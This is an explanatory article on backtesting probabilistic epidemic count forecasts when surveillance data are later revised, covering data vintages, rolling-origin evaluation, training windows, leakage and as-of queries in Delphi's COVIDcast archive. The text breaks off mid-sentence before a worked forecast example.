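# Backtesting probabilistic count forecasts when the data are later revised

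## What is being tested, and why the data keep changing

A backtest estimates how well a forecasting method would have done if it had been used in the past. The tester picks a series of past dates, gives the method only the data available on each date, records its forecasts for the following days or weeks, and compares them with what happened. Banks backtest their risk models, and oceanographers do the same with wave models, which they call hindcasting.

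Health agencies revise their counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths after publishing them. The count for a given week may change seven days later, and the agency may still be adjusting it months on. Past share prices, by contrast, are easy to reconstruct because a closing price almost never changes. Most of the difficulty in backtesting epidemic forecasts comes from finding out which counts were available on each past date and deciding which version of the outcome to score the forecast against.

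### A forecast as a distribution

A point forecast is a single number, such as 580 flu admissions next week. A probabilistic forecast is a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible count and so shows how uncertain the forecaster is. That uncertainty is often large. *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), a weekly page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gave a range of 8,300 to 34,400 national admissions for the week ending 28 November 2026, less than three weeks after the forecast date.

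Forecasters usually write a distribution down as probabilities, as samples or as quantiles.

The most direct way to express a probabilistic forecast is to divide the possible outcomes into bins and give each bin a probability. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) describes a CDC challenge in which teams forecast the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The bins were half a percentage point wide up to 13%, with a last bin for anything higher. For small counts, a bin can be a single number, such as zero, one or two cases.

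Samples come from running a model forward many times, with each run giving one possible path of future counts. If 300 of 1,000 paths have more than 50 admissions next week, the forecast probability of more than 50 admissions is 30%.

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) includes a forecast of flu admissions in Massachusetts that a simple baseline model made on 17 December 2022. For the week ending 24 December, its 5% quantile was 496, its median 582 and its 95% quantile 668, so the model gave a 90% chance to a count between 496 and 668. The actual count was above that range. One miss proves little, because a good 90% interval should miss one time in ten. Judging the model takes many forecasts and a scoring rule, a formula that grades a distribution against the outcome.

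Samples convert easily into quantiles, but to get weekly quantiles from daily samples, the forecaster has to add up the seven days within each simulated path and then take quantiles of the totals. CDC's guide to formatting forecasts warns against adding up daily quantiles to get weekly ones. Seven daily 95% quantiles sum to the weekly 95% quantile only if the seven daily counts always rise and fall together. The guide lists 23 quantile levels: every 5% from 5% to 95%, plus 1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%.

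### Dates, lags and vintages

The *forecast origin* is the date the forecaster issues the forecast, and the model may use nothing released later. The *horizon* is the time from the origin to the period being forecast. The Massachusetts forecast had its origin on 17 December and a horizon of one week.

Projects number their forecast horizons differently, so it is easy to misread one by a week or two. In the 2015–16 challenge, "one week ahead" meant the week that had just ended, because the CDC published its figures about a week late. FluSight, the CDC's current flu forecasting platform, numbers its horizons from −1 to 3 weeks and calls that same week −1. "One week ahead" scores from 2016 and 2026 are therefore not comparable. A *nowcast* is an estimate for a recent period whose count is still incomplete. The US platform in *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting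 in the United States* (2026) collects daily estimates from 31 days back to 10 days ahead, since genetic sequences tend to arrive weeks after the swab.

The *reference date* is the day or week to which the counted events belong. The *report date* is the day on which a value for that reference date came out, and the *lag* is the time between the two. If a hospital admits a patient on 3 March and the record reaches the data set on 10 March, the lag is seven days. In many forecast files, however, the reference_date column holds the official as-of date of the forecast, which is close to the "forecast origin". The date of the predicted events is in the target_end_date column.

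A *vintage* is the whole data set as it stood on one report date. The word comes from economics, where *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) uses it for data as they looked at a given time. *Finalised data* are a late vintage that people have agreed to treat as settled, so the phrase means little without a date.

### How a count changes after publication

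A person falls ill, gets tested some days later, and waits for the laboratory result. The result goes to a local health department, then to a state or national one, and each may work in weekly batches. Someone then has to choose which date to file the case under. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani (2021), in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting*, found that US health departments used the label "cases" for COVID-19 counts dated by publication on a website, report to the authority, test, specimen collection or, occasionally, first symptoms.

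The choice of date determines how late reports affect the series. If the agency files by the date of the event, late reports raise the values for past days, which is called *backfill*. If it files by report date, the values for past days mostly stay the same, and a late batch appears as a spike on the day it arrives. Such a spike is a *reporting artefact*, a value caused by the reporting process rather than the epidemic.

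Late reports are the most common and most regular reason for revision. German COVID-19 hospitalisation counts were badly affected. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* that the German authorities filed each patient under the date of the positive test, so the lag included the time from test to hospital as well as the time from hospital to database. Some values took months to settle. Insurance claims are also slow. According to Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, many claims-based COVID-19 indicators were typically off by more than 10% at first and took about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values. Late reporting also occurs outside medicine, and *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) documents it for counts of violent events in Africa.

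Late reports can also lower a figure if it is a percentage. US flu surveillance publishes the percentage of outpatient visits that are for flu-like illness, and clinics that report late may have a lower percentage than those that report early. The figure for one US region in the third week of 2015 was first published as 6.2%, then revised to 5.6% a week later and finally to 5.0%, according to *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*.

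Corrections are harder to plan for. During the pandemic, audits and cleared backlogs produced huge false spikes and drops in public health data, and Rosenfeld and Tibshirani judged these revisions much less systematic than those in claims data. A model can learn that Tuesday's count usually grows by a fifth, but it can't predict that a county will find 4,000 mislaid tests in March.

Counts also change through reclassification, when the events stay the same but the definition changes. In August 2020 the UK began to count a COVID-19 death in its headline figure only if it occurred within 28 days of a positive test. UKHSA's *Behind the headlines* (2020), a post on the UK health agency's blog, reports that this lowered the total by 5,377. Forecasters working in July could not have predicted this reduction from the data.

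### A five-week example

Suppose an agency publishes a count for each week as the week closes. The first figure is 80% complete, the figure a week later is 96% complete, and after two weeks the count is final. We hold these percentages fixed to make the arithmetic easy to follow, though in practice they vary by week and place.

| Reference week | First published (lag 0) | One week later (lag 1) | Settled (lag 2) |
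|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 120 | 125 |
| 3 | 120 | 144 | 150 |
| 4 | 160 | 192 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | 240 | 250 |

Each row of the table follows one week's count as it becomes more complete. A forecaster never sees a whole column, because on any given day the recent weeks are at different lags. When week 4 first comes out, weeks 1 and 2 have settled, week 3 is at 96% of its final count, and week 4 is at 80%. The vintage is therefore 100, 125, 144, 160.

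In the vintage, the epidemic appears to be slowing, when in fact it accelerated in week 4. Growth is 25%, 15% and 11% in the vintage, but 25%, 20% and 33% in the settled series. The previous week's vintage was even more misleading, with counts of 100, 120 and 120 that suggested a plateau. Johnson and colleagues describe the same false decline in real surveillance data. A backtest that uses the settled counts of 100, 125, 150 and 200 at this origin gives the method better information about week 4 than anyone had at the time, so its scores will usually make the method look better than it is.

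It helps to split each count by the lag at which its reports arrived. Here are the new reports for each week, as of the first publication of week 4:

| Reference week | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 125 |
| 3 | 120 | 24 | not yet in | 144 |
| 4 | 160 | not yet in | not yet in | 160 |

Epidemiologists call this layout the *reporting triangle* because the known cells in a longer series form a triangle, with the bottom right corner missing. Actuaries, who have the same problem with insurance claims, call it a run-off triangle, as *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) notes. The missing counts here will turn out to be 6, 32 and 8. Nowcasting means estimating them to complete the rectangle, which *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes as a square.

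### Where the practice came from

Economists were the first to face this problem on a large scale, because governments revise national accounts for decades. Croushore and Stark, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, described a seven-year project to recover US economic data as they stood in the middle of every quarter since November 1965. Much of the data existed only on paper, so assistants typed it in from old government publications. The team left out any figure until they could establish when it had become public, which is still a good rule for anyone rebuilding old data.

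Their best-known illustration is US output growth in the first quarter of 1977. The first estimate was an annual rate of 5.2%. It rose to 9.6% after a large revision in late 1980, fell to 5.6% by February 1986, and was 5.0% in 2000. Comparing only the first and last values would hide the large revisions in between, and anyone who had taken the 1980 value as final would have been more than four points above the 2000 figure.

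Epidemic forecasting came to the subject through contests. The CDC ran its first flu challenge in the winter of 2013–14, and nine teams submitted 13 forecasts. Only one of the 13 placed the season's peak within a week of the truth, according to *Results from the centers for disease control and prevention’s predict the 2013–2014*. The organisers then required probabilities and a standard file format. By 2015–16 there were 14 models, and McGowan and colleagues found that short-term forecasts were less accurate when the latest figure available to the forecaster later changed a lot. Their comparison adjusted for the week of the forecast but not for the region, so the result may reflect regions with poor reporting being hard to forecast for other reasons.

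The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub followed in April 2020. A *forecast hub* is a platform that collects forecasts from many teams in one format before anyone knows the outcome. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how this one worked. Each week teams uploaded files of predictions, and software checked the format. The hub put a public time stamp on every file, stored the observed counts alongside, and combined the week's forecasts into a single forecast, called an ensemble. It also ran a simple baseline forecast, centred on the latest observed value, with a spread based on past weekly changes. By May 2022 the hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models. The CDC published the ensemble, but stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021 because they had proved unreliable.

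Kim and colleagues counted 31 hubs in March 2026, some of them for training or model development. Hubs time-stamp their forecasts, so a forecast that was in a public repository on 12 October can't have used data from November. A backtest has no such time stamp, and a forecast computed today "as of" 12 October can use November data, often by accident. But a hub only has forecasts from models that teams submitted at the time, so testing a new method, or a new version of an old one, means waiting several seasons or running a backtest.

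Live data are also still incomplete. For the flu forecast of 11 November 2026, CDC listed 30 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole as having fewer than 80% of hospitals reporting for the latest week.

### The steps of a backtest

1. Fix the forecast origins, the horizons, the length of the training data and the timing of refits before looking at any scores.
2. For each origin, recover the vintage of that date. In the example, the origin at the end of week 4 gets 100, 125, 144, 160.
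3. Deal with negative and implausible values in that vintage, by rules a forecaster could have applied on the day.
4. Decide what the method should do about recent counts that are still incomplete.
5. Fit the method, produce a predictive distribution for each horizon and store it unaltered.
6. Score each distribution against the observed count, having settled beforehand which version of the count to use. Week 5 alone offers 200, 240 and 250.
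7. Compare the scores with those of a baseline and of rival methods on the same dates, places and horizons.
8. Search for *information leakage*, meaning anything in the run that nobody could have known at the origin.

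## Scheduling the forecast origins, training windows and refits

The simplest way to test a forecasting method is to fit it on the first part of a series and score it on the rest, but the result then depends heavily on the split date. If the split falls just before a backlog is cleared or at the peak of a wave, a poor model can beat a good one by luck, according to documentation from the R Project. Testers therefore move the split date, called the forecast origin, forward through the series and repeat the test at each one. This procedure is called rolling-origin evaluation. Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, argued that researchers had never properly analysed the choices it involves, which made their studies hard to replicate or compare.

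### The rolling-origin procedure

1. Choose the origins. List the dates in advance, leaving enough data before the first one to train on and enough after the last one to score the longest horizon.
2. Cut the data. Take the vintage of the origin date and drop everything outside the training window.
3. Refit the model if the schedule calls for it, doing all tuning and estimation on the data from step 2.
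4. Forecast every horizon, as a full predictive distribution.
5. Store each distribution with its origin, horizon, place and vintage date.
6. Advance to the next origin and go back to step 2, until the list runs out.

A backtest with T days of data, a training window of W days, a longest horizon of H days and s days between origins can have up to (T − W − H)/s + 1 origins, with the fraction rounded down. Three years of daily counts, a 100-day window, a 28-day horizon and weekly origins give 139 origins, or 3,892 daily forecasts for each place.

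Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. The cut has to use the report date, because cutting the settled series by reference date leaves in revisions that came out after the forecast origin.

Any data processing should come after the series is cut at the forecast origin. A centred seven-day average taken over the whole series uses three days of future data to compute the value for the origin date. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists smoothing, normalising and decomposing a series before the split as common ways for test data to leak into training.

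### Why shuffled cross-validation fails

Much machine-learning work uses cross-validation instead. The tester shuffles the observations, divides them into, say, five groups, and predicts each group with a model trained on the other four. This makes full use of the data, and it works well if the observations are independent.

Weekly counts are not independent, so a model trained on later weeks can interpolate the week it is meant to forecast. In the settled series from the example, the counts for weeks 3, 4 and 5 were 150, 200 and 250. A model trained on weeks 3 and 5 can predict week 4 exactly by taking the midpoint, but a forecaster at the end of week 3 would not have the week 5 count.

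Shuffling weeks between the training and test sets causes more trouble when the data are later revised. A shuffled training set contains weeks from before and after the test week, so nobody could have had that data set on any date, and no vintage exists for it.

In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) measured how well different test designs estimate a model's error on later data. Cross-validation was usable on artificial stationary series, whose average, variability and correlation between neighbouring values stay the same over time. On 62 real series, which may have changed in several ways over time, the designs that kept the time order gave the most accurate estimates. Epidemic counts are far from stationary because of waves, new variants and changes in testing.

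Some versions of cross-validation keep observations in unbroken blocks and leave out the data on either side of the test block. This reduces the gap-filling problem, but the models still train on data from after the test period, so a model tested on autumn 2020 would have learned from the Omicron wave. Choosing only the forecast origins at random does no harm. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) cites evidence that testing at several randomly chosen points, with training data from before each one, works best for non-stationary series.

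### How much history to train on

An expanding window keeps all the data back to the start of the series. A moving window has a fixed length and drops its oldest data as the origin advances. The usual argument for moving windows is that the process behind the data changes, so old data mislead. The argument against them is that estimates from fewer data are noisier.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, worked out how these two effects trade off after a structural break, a lasting change in the process such as a new variant or case definition. They showed that the standard advice to use only data from after the break is often wrong.

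The simplest case of their result is a forecaster who predicts next week's growth as the average growth over the window. Suppose the window holds v weeks, of which v₁ come from before the break, the break shifted true growth by δ, and weekly growth varies around its true value with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error, beyond the noise in next week's value that nobody can predict, is

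δ²(v₁/v)² + σ²/v

The first term is the squared bias from old data and the second is the estimation noise. Let σ be 10 percentage points, and let the break have happened four weeks ago:

| Window | Weeks from before the break | Extra error if growth shifted by 5 points | Extra error if growth shifted by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 weeks | 4 | 19 | 113 |
| 20 weeks | 16 | 21 | 261 |

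After a small shift, the 8-week window does best, although half its data predate the shift, and even the 20-week window beats the 4-week one. After a large shift, including any data from before it makes the forecasts much worse. Pesaran and Timmermann show more generally that older data help more when the break is small, when it is recent, and when the series became noisier at the break.

In practice nobody knows the size or date of the break. The general result also assumes that the predictors are independent of the errors, which fails for a model that predicts counts from past counts. For that case, Pesaran and Timmermann ran 5,000 simulations of each of several kinds of break. When the break was large, it was fairly easy to date, and using only later data worked well. When it was small, the estimated dates were poor. In one experiment the break came at observation 25 of 100, but the average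 estimate was observation 16. Averaging the forecasts from many window lengths then worked better than trying to date the break. With no break, the expanding window gave the best forecasts, as expected.

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, favoured moving windows. They argued that even if the economy never changed, the definitions, budgets, staff and procedures of the agencies measuring it would, and so would the published series. This reasoning also fits health data well. They treated the window as part of what a test compares, because their definition of a "forecasting method" includes the model, the way of estimating it and the data used to estimate it. Estimation matters because people use the forecasts, and a good model makes bad forecasts when its parameters are badly estimated.

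The best evidence on windows for revised data instead favours the expanding window, though it comes from economics. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, simulated quarterly series that change abruptly and compared forecasts over the next ten quarters. The expanding window was the most accurate in 52 of 108 set-ups with one kind of revision and 55 of 108 with another. Moving windows of 20 and 40 quarters rarely did better. The main exception was a large change that made the series much more persistent, where the 20-quarter window cut the error by up to 14%. For real US inflation after the early 1980s, the alternatives had errors 7.5% to 52.9% larger than those of the expanding window.

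These results probably don't carry over to epidemics. In the ten quarters after a break, a 20-quarter window still consists mostly of old data, so its estimates are noisier than a longer window's but not much less affected by the old data. Epidemic growth can reverse within a month, and daily data fill a new window quickly. McDonald and colleagues used a window of only 21 days for COVID-19.

Short training windows have a drawback specific to revised data, because incomplete counts make up a larger share of them. In the example, counts settle after two weeks, so two of the four values in a four-week window are still too low, compared with two of 52 in a 52-week window.

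There is little direct evidence from disease counts on the choice of training window. *Evaluation of Bayesian spatiotemporal infectious disease models for prospective surveillance analysis* (Kim, Lawson and colleagues, 2023) fitted models to weekly COVID-19 cases in New Jersey and South Carolina with windows of 52, 7 and 3 weeks. It compared the Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, with the negative binomial, whose variance can be larger. The negative binomial fitted far better on 52 weeks of New Jersey data, but the Poisson fitted slightly better on three weeks around a turning point. So a ranking of models found with one window may not hold with another. The study can't show which window is best because it used different stretches of the epidemic for different windows, and it left that comparison to future work.

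Comparing training windows only on point error can miss large differences in interval coverage. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in epidemics pertaining to notifiable infectious diseases in China*, forecast monthly flu cases in one Chinese county for 2022 and 2023. They trained once on data from 2013 to 2021 and once on data from 2018 to 2021, because flu surveillance had changed in 2017. The average error was about 130 cases with the long window and 127 with the short one. But the 95% intervals contained the actual count in only 63% of months with the long window, against 92% with the short one. Including the older years, which had fewer cases, had made the intervals too narrow. The short window's intervals were more than four times as wide, so its forecasts were not much more informative despite their better coverage. This evidence covers only one county over 24 months.

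### How often to refit, and how far apart to put the origins

Tashman distinguished updating a model, which means giving it the newest data but keeping its old coefficients, from recalibrating it, which means re-estimating the coefficients. A backtest that refits once a month can still issue forecasts every week, and each forecast needs its own data vintage as input.

Refitting less often mainly reduces computing costs. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten machine-learning models on 28,298 daily sales series from Walmart and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, with schedules ranging from constant retraining to none. Retraining less often left point and probabilistic forecasts about as accurate. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports savings of up to 75% in computing costs and finds that forecasts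 also become more stable from one date to the next.

All of those models were "global", meaning that each was fitted to thousands of series at once, so a few new observations hardly change it. Separate models for each series are more sensitive to the schedule. A disease model fitted to 50 states also has much less data than a model of Walmart's sales, and it has to deal with new variants, which a sales model does not. Revisions are another reason to refit, since a model fitted in March used the March vintage, and some of those counts have changed by April.

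The safest schedule is the one the forecaster would follow in real use. If a health department will refit its model every Monday, the backtest should too. If that takes too much computation, the tester should compare weekly and less frequent refits on a sample of origins, to see how much worse the forecasts get with fewer refits.

If forecasts are issued weekly, the origins should be weekly too, on the weekday when the forecasts would go out, because the latest count may be less complete on a Monday than on a Thursday. Daily origins give more forecasts, but the evidence doesn't grow in proportion, because neighbouring forecasts overlap and tend to go wrong together. Covering a longer period is usually more useful. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, used a test period of one full year so that seasonal swings would not distort the result. One year contains only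 one flu season, so several years would be better for flu forecasts.

### One model per horizon, or one model run forward

There are two ways to forecast 28 days ahead. A *direct* approach fits a separate model for each horizon, so one model predicts tomorrow and another predicts day 28. An *iterated* approach fits one model to predict the next day and applies it repeatedly, using each prediction as input for the next.

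Small errors build up in an iterated forecast. If the model overstates daily growth by 1%, the forecast is 32% too high after 28 days. A direct model avoids this, but it has fewer examples to learn from. If each example pairs 12 days of input with one later count, a 100-day window holds 88 examples for a one-day horizon but only 61 for a 28-day horizon. The most recent of those 61 has inputs that end four weeks before the origin. A direct model therefore adapts slowly to a change in how the epidemic spreads.

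That four-week delay can also lead the tester to train on future data by accident. If the tester builds the examples from the full series and then keeps those whose inputs end before the origin, the training targets will include up to 28 days of counts from after the origin.

An iterated model that simulates whole paths has one clear advantage for probabilistic forecasts: its daily forecasts can be summed into weekly totals. Direct models give a separate distribution for each day but not the dependence between days, which is needed to get the distribution of a weekly total.

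### Tuning inside each origin

Most models have settings that the fitting procedure doesn't estimate, such as the window length, the strength of smoothing or the size of a neural network, so the tester has to choose them. A tester who runs the whole backtest with each setting and keeps the best is using the outcomes at every origin to pick the model that forecasts them.

Tuning has to be repeated at each forecast origin, using only the data in that origin's training window. With a 100-day window, the tester fits each candidate on the first 80 days, compares their forecasts for the last 20, and refits the best one on all 100 days before making the real forecast. Pesaran and Timmermann chose window lengths this way, keeping the last quarter of the data for validation. They warned that a long validation period favours choices that used to work, while a short one makes the choice depend more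 on chance. Aygün and colleagues used a six-week validation window to forecast COVID-19.

Long horizons also need extra care, because a candidate may be fitted on counts from after the forecast's origin. A 28-day forecast for day 90 has its origin on day 62, so a candidate fitted on counts up to day 80 uses 18 days of data that would not have been available. The real forecast at day 100 still uses no future data, but the tester may have picked the wrong setting for it.

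Tuning at every origin can be slow. Tuning once, on data from before the first origin, and then keeping the settings fixed also avoids leakage, but settings chosen for the first wave may suit later waves badly.

Nested tuning accounts for the choices a program makes, but not for those a person makes after seeing the results, such as dropping a predictor or changing the window and then running the backtest again. The defence is to set aside a later block of origins, develop the method on the earlier ones, and test it on the later block only once, at the end.

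Suppose 20 models are all exactly as good as the baseline, so each has a true error ratio of 1.00, and the backtest measures that ratio with a standard error of 0.03. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 20 will score about 0.94 on average, and the best of 100 such models about 0.92. The winner seems to beat the baseline by 6% or 8%, but that advantage disappears on new origins. Real candidates resemble each other, which usually makes the apparent advantage smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

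A researcher can also choose the window length or the start of the test period to suit the hypothesis. According to *forecast evaluation tests a new approach*, moving the boundary between training and test data can completely reverse a result. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, proposed evaluating the forecasts over a wide range of window lengths, with tests that account for the search across lengths. Even without their tests, showing the scores for several lengths takes little effort and makes a lucky choice visible.

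A large pretrained model's training data may include the test period, in which case testing on a late block does not prevent leakage. Cutting off the input at the forecast origin does not remove what the model learned in training. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends testing such models on data from after their training cutoff, or on live forecasts.

### SpatialEpiBench

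*SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) applied the same rolling-origin schedule to a family of epidemic models. These models forecast many regions together and use a map of which regions border each other, on the theory that an outbreak in one region is an early warning for its neighbours. Several earlier papers had tested such models on a single split in time.

The benchmark has 11 data sets, nine daily and two weekly. The weekly sets cover US flu-like illness from 2010 to 2019 and US deaths from pneumonia, flu or COVID-19. The daily sets cover COVID-19 cases in the United States, Canada and Australia, and US test positivity, doctor visits, outpatient and inpatient insurance claims, and two series of hospital admissions. Lyu and colleagues compared 11 spatial methods with three that treat each region separately: a simple linear model, a standard autoregressive model, and a baseline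 that repeats the last observed value.

At each refit, Lyu and colleagues trained the models from scratch on the latest 100 observations, using the first 80% for fitting and the last 20% for validation. They used the fitted models to forecast from the next eight origins before refitting. Horizons ranged from 1 to 28 days for daily data and 1 to 4 weeks for weekly data. The neural networks used a separate model for each horizon, with the last 12 observations as input, while the autoregressive model ran forward through the horizons. They tuned the settings once, on the first training window.

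Every method beat the last-value baseline less than half the time, and almost all had larger errors than the baseline overall. On the flu data, all of them did worse than the baseline at one week ahead, and a few did slightly better at four weeks. Even during outbreaks, when repeating the last value should do badly, all but two methods did significantly worse than the baseline, consistently predicting too few cases.

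Lyu and colleagues then added epidemiological features to the models, such as day-of-week effects or equations for how infection spreads, and chose the best combination for each method and data set. This cut the error by 9% on average. They call this figure optimistic because it assumes a forecaster would have known the right combination. Many methods still had higher error than the baseline, and the spatial methods had no consistent advantage over the others.

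They also had an AI agent write and improve a new spatial model using only the flu data, then tested the model on all 11 data sets. It beat the baseline on six. When they removed the parts that used the map, most of the benefit often remained, which suggests that the map wasn't what helped.

The schedule put neural networks at a disadvantage. A training window of 100 observations covers about one COVID-19 wave in daily data and less than two flu seasons in weekly data. Refitting every eight steps leaves nearly two months between refits on weekly data. Lyu and colleagues reran five data sets with 200 observations, two of them from outside the original 11. The best method's error fell from 0.914 to 0.818 on US cases and from 0.824 to 0.811 on flu, rose on one data set and stayed the same on two. The same method came first each time, so a longer window did not change the result for the spatial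 models as a group. Repeating the last value is also a weak baseline for flu, with an error of 1.08, against 0.82 for repeating the value from the same week of the previous year.

All nine measures in the benchmark evaluate point forecasts, because most of the models produce nothing else. A model could score worse than its rivals on all nine and still estimate the uncertainty better.

SpatialEpiBench used finalised snapshots rather than vintages, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about revisions in real time. Their forecasts use only data for dates before the origin, but those data include later revisions. This helps both the baseline and the networks. In the five-week example, repeating the settled count for week 4 predicts 200 for week 5, which is 50 below the final count of 250. Repeating the count available at the time predicts 160, which is 90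 too low. A network trained on vintages might learn to correct for the initial undercount, but the baseline can't, so the gap between them could shrink or even reverse on the data that forecasters had.

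## Rebuilding the data as they stood at each forecast origin

Rebuilding the data as they stood at a past forecast origin requires an archive that keeps every published value with its publication date. A file of the latest counts is not enough, because each update overwrites the old values.

### How an archive stores revisions

COVIDcast is an archive of this kind, run by Delphi, a research group founded at Carnegie Mellon University. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes its more than 170 measures of the US epidemic from 12 sources, including insurance claims, surveys and official counts. Many outside sources kept no convenient public record of their revisions, so Delphi collected even the published case and death counts and stored the changes.

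Each row of the archive has a place, a reference date, a report date and a value. McDonald (2025), in *Introduction to Panel Data in Epidemiology*, shows the first few rows for the share of California doctor visits that were for COVID-like illness on 1 June 2020:

| Reference date | Report date | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2020 | 6 June 2020 | 2.14% |
| 1 June 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 2.14% |
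| 1 June 2020 | 9 June 2020 | 2.11% |
| 1 June 2020 | 10 June 2020 | 2.13% |
| 1 June 2020 | 11 June 2020 | 2.20% |
| 1 June 2020 | 12 June 2020 | 2.23% |

A year later the figure for the same day was 2.75%. The archive has no row for 7 June because it stores only changes.

An *as-of query* returns the vintage of a chosen date. It drops every row reported after that date, then keeps the row with the latest report date for each place and reference date. As of 7 June, the California figure is therefore the 2.14% published on 6 June. In the five-week example, the archive holds three rows for week 3, with values of 120, 144 and 150 reported at the ends of weeks 3, 4 and 5. A query as of the end of week 4 returns 144.

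A missing row means "no change", so a withdrawn count stays in every later vintage unless a new row records the deletion. Delphi requires users to record a deletion as an empty value or a flag.

Economists usually lay the same information out as a grid, with a row for each period and a column for each release. rOpenSci's *Introduction to reviser* describes an R package for such data that accepts either publication dates or release numbers as column labels. Release numbers are enough for studying how much the figures change, but reconstructing the vintage of 1 August also requires the date of each release.

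### Checking the result of a query

COVIDcast returns the latest values by default, according to Delphi's *COVIDcast Epidata API*, so a tester who leaves out the as-of date gets finalised data. A query for data "issued" on a date returns only the values that changed on that date. When McDonald requested Ohio's COVID-19 deaths for five issue dates, he got only four rows. To see the whole series as it stood on each date, he had to run a separate as-of query for each one.

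A query can also return data issued after the requested date even when the user appears to have written it correctly. Delphi's *V3/V4 to V5 Migration Guide*, for users moving to its new interface in late 2026, shows old-style and new-style queries for weekly emergency department data as of 1 January 2025. The new query returns rows published on 27 December 2024, but the old one returns rows issued in September 2026. The guide nevertheless presents the two results as the same data with different column names.

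The date format is the likely cause. Delphi's *Date Coding and Revisions* explains that the old interface codes weekly dates as a year and a week number, such as 202501. The query used 20250101, which is larger than any week code, so the filter would have removed nothing. A one-line check that no report date in the vintage is later than the forecast origin catches this mistake.

The two interfaces also label weeks differently. The old one uses the first day of the week and the new one uses the last, so the week labelled 29 September 2024 in the old interface is labelled 5 October in the new one. A tester who joins files from both without converting the labels will misalign the weeks, and a lag computed from the old label is six days longer than one computed from the new label.

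Storing the vintage's identity with every forecast lets anyone who later doubts a result check which data the model had. macroforecast's guide *Real-Time Vintages* describes a forecasting package for economists that records the vintage in each forecast row and also keeps a list matching origins to vintages.

### Running a backtest from the archive

Delphi's R package epiprocess stores the archive and extracts vintages, and its epipredict package fits the forecasting models. Delphi's worked example uses the doctor-visit data for California, Florida, New York and Texas from June 2020 to November 2021.

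The first step is to load the rows into an archive and look at how much the values change. Delphi's summary of this series covers 1,956 state-days, all of which changed after first publication, 56 times on average. For more than 95% of them, the published values varied by at least 10%. The median state-day took five days to come within 20% of its latest value, but one took 67 days.

Next, the tester extracts one vintage and makes a trial forecast from it. Once that works, the function epix_slide repeats both steps at every origin. In Delphi's example, it rebuilds the vintage for each monthly origin from September 2020 to November 2021, cuts it to roughly the last 120 days and passes it to the model, which forecasts 1, 7, 14, 21 and 28 days ahead.

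Delphi also runs the same model on a fake archive that contains only the final values, with each report date set to its reference date. This removes all revisions and delays. For California in March 2021, the forecast from the true vintage starts just above 10% of visits, close to the values reported at the time. The forecast from the fake archive starts at 5%, close to the final values, but it uses revisions that were not yet available in March.

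### Latency changes the horizon

*Latency* is the gap between the date of a vintage and the last reference date for which it has a value. Delphi's vintage of 1 August 2020 ends on 25 July, so its latency is seven days.

If the data available on 1 August end on 25 July, a model has to predict 14 days past its last data point to forecast 8 August, one week after the origin. Counting only seven days from that point would give a forecast for 1 August, the day the forecast is made. The number of steps is always the horizon plus the latency. A backtest on finalised data cut at 1 August would have values up to that day and need only seven steps, so its task would be easier even if no value had ever been revised.

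Latency also leaves a direct model with fewer training examples. With 100 observations and 12 days of input, a model for a 28-day horizon has 61 examples. With a seven-day latency, it has to predict 35 steps ahead and has only 54 examples.

A fixed correction won't work because latency varies. By 6 April 2021 it had fallen to three days in the same series, and without an adjustment the software dated that day's forecast 3 April. Blank rows can also hide latency. Delphi describes the 1 June 2021 vintage as ending on 29 May, but the latest date in the printed table is 31 May, apparently because the archive has blank rows for days still awaiting data. A program that uses the latest date would calculate a latency of one day instead of three. Delphi's backtesting example drops the blank rows first.

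*Adjust ahead*, the GitHub proposal that brought latency adjustment into epipredict, discusses several ways to make the adjustment. Suppose the latency is three days, the horizon is seven, and the model normally uses the values from 0, 7 and 14 days back. One method counts the horizon from the origin, so the model is trained to predict ten days past its last value. Another keeps the seven-day horizon and uses values from 3, 10 and 17 days before the origin. For a single series, the two methods produce the same training pairs. The second is more flexible when there are several predictors, since each can have its own delay. Filling the gap by repeating the last value is simpler, but it adds days on which the epidemic appears not to change.

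Latency may also differ between places. A developer's comment on GitHub suggests treating it as a fault when a place is more than a month behind the others, because either the place has stopped reporting, and a forecast makes little sense, or the data download is broken.

### The same forecast on two versions of the data

A very simple forecasting rule shows how much the vintage matters. The rule assumes that next week's growth ratio will equal the last one, so it multiplies the latest count by its ratio to the count before. Here is the forecast for week 5 of the example, made at the end of week 4:

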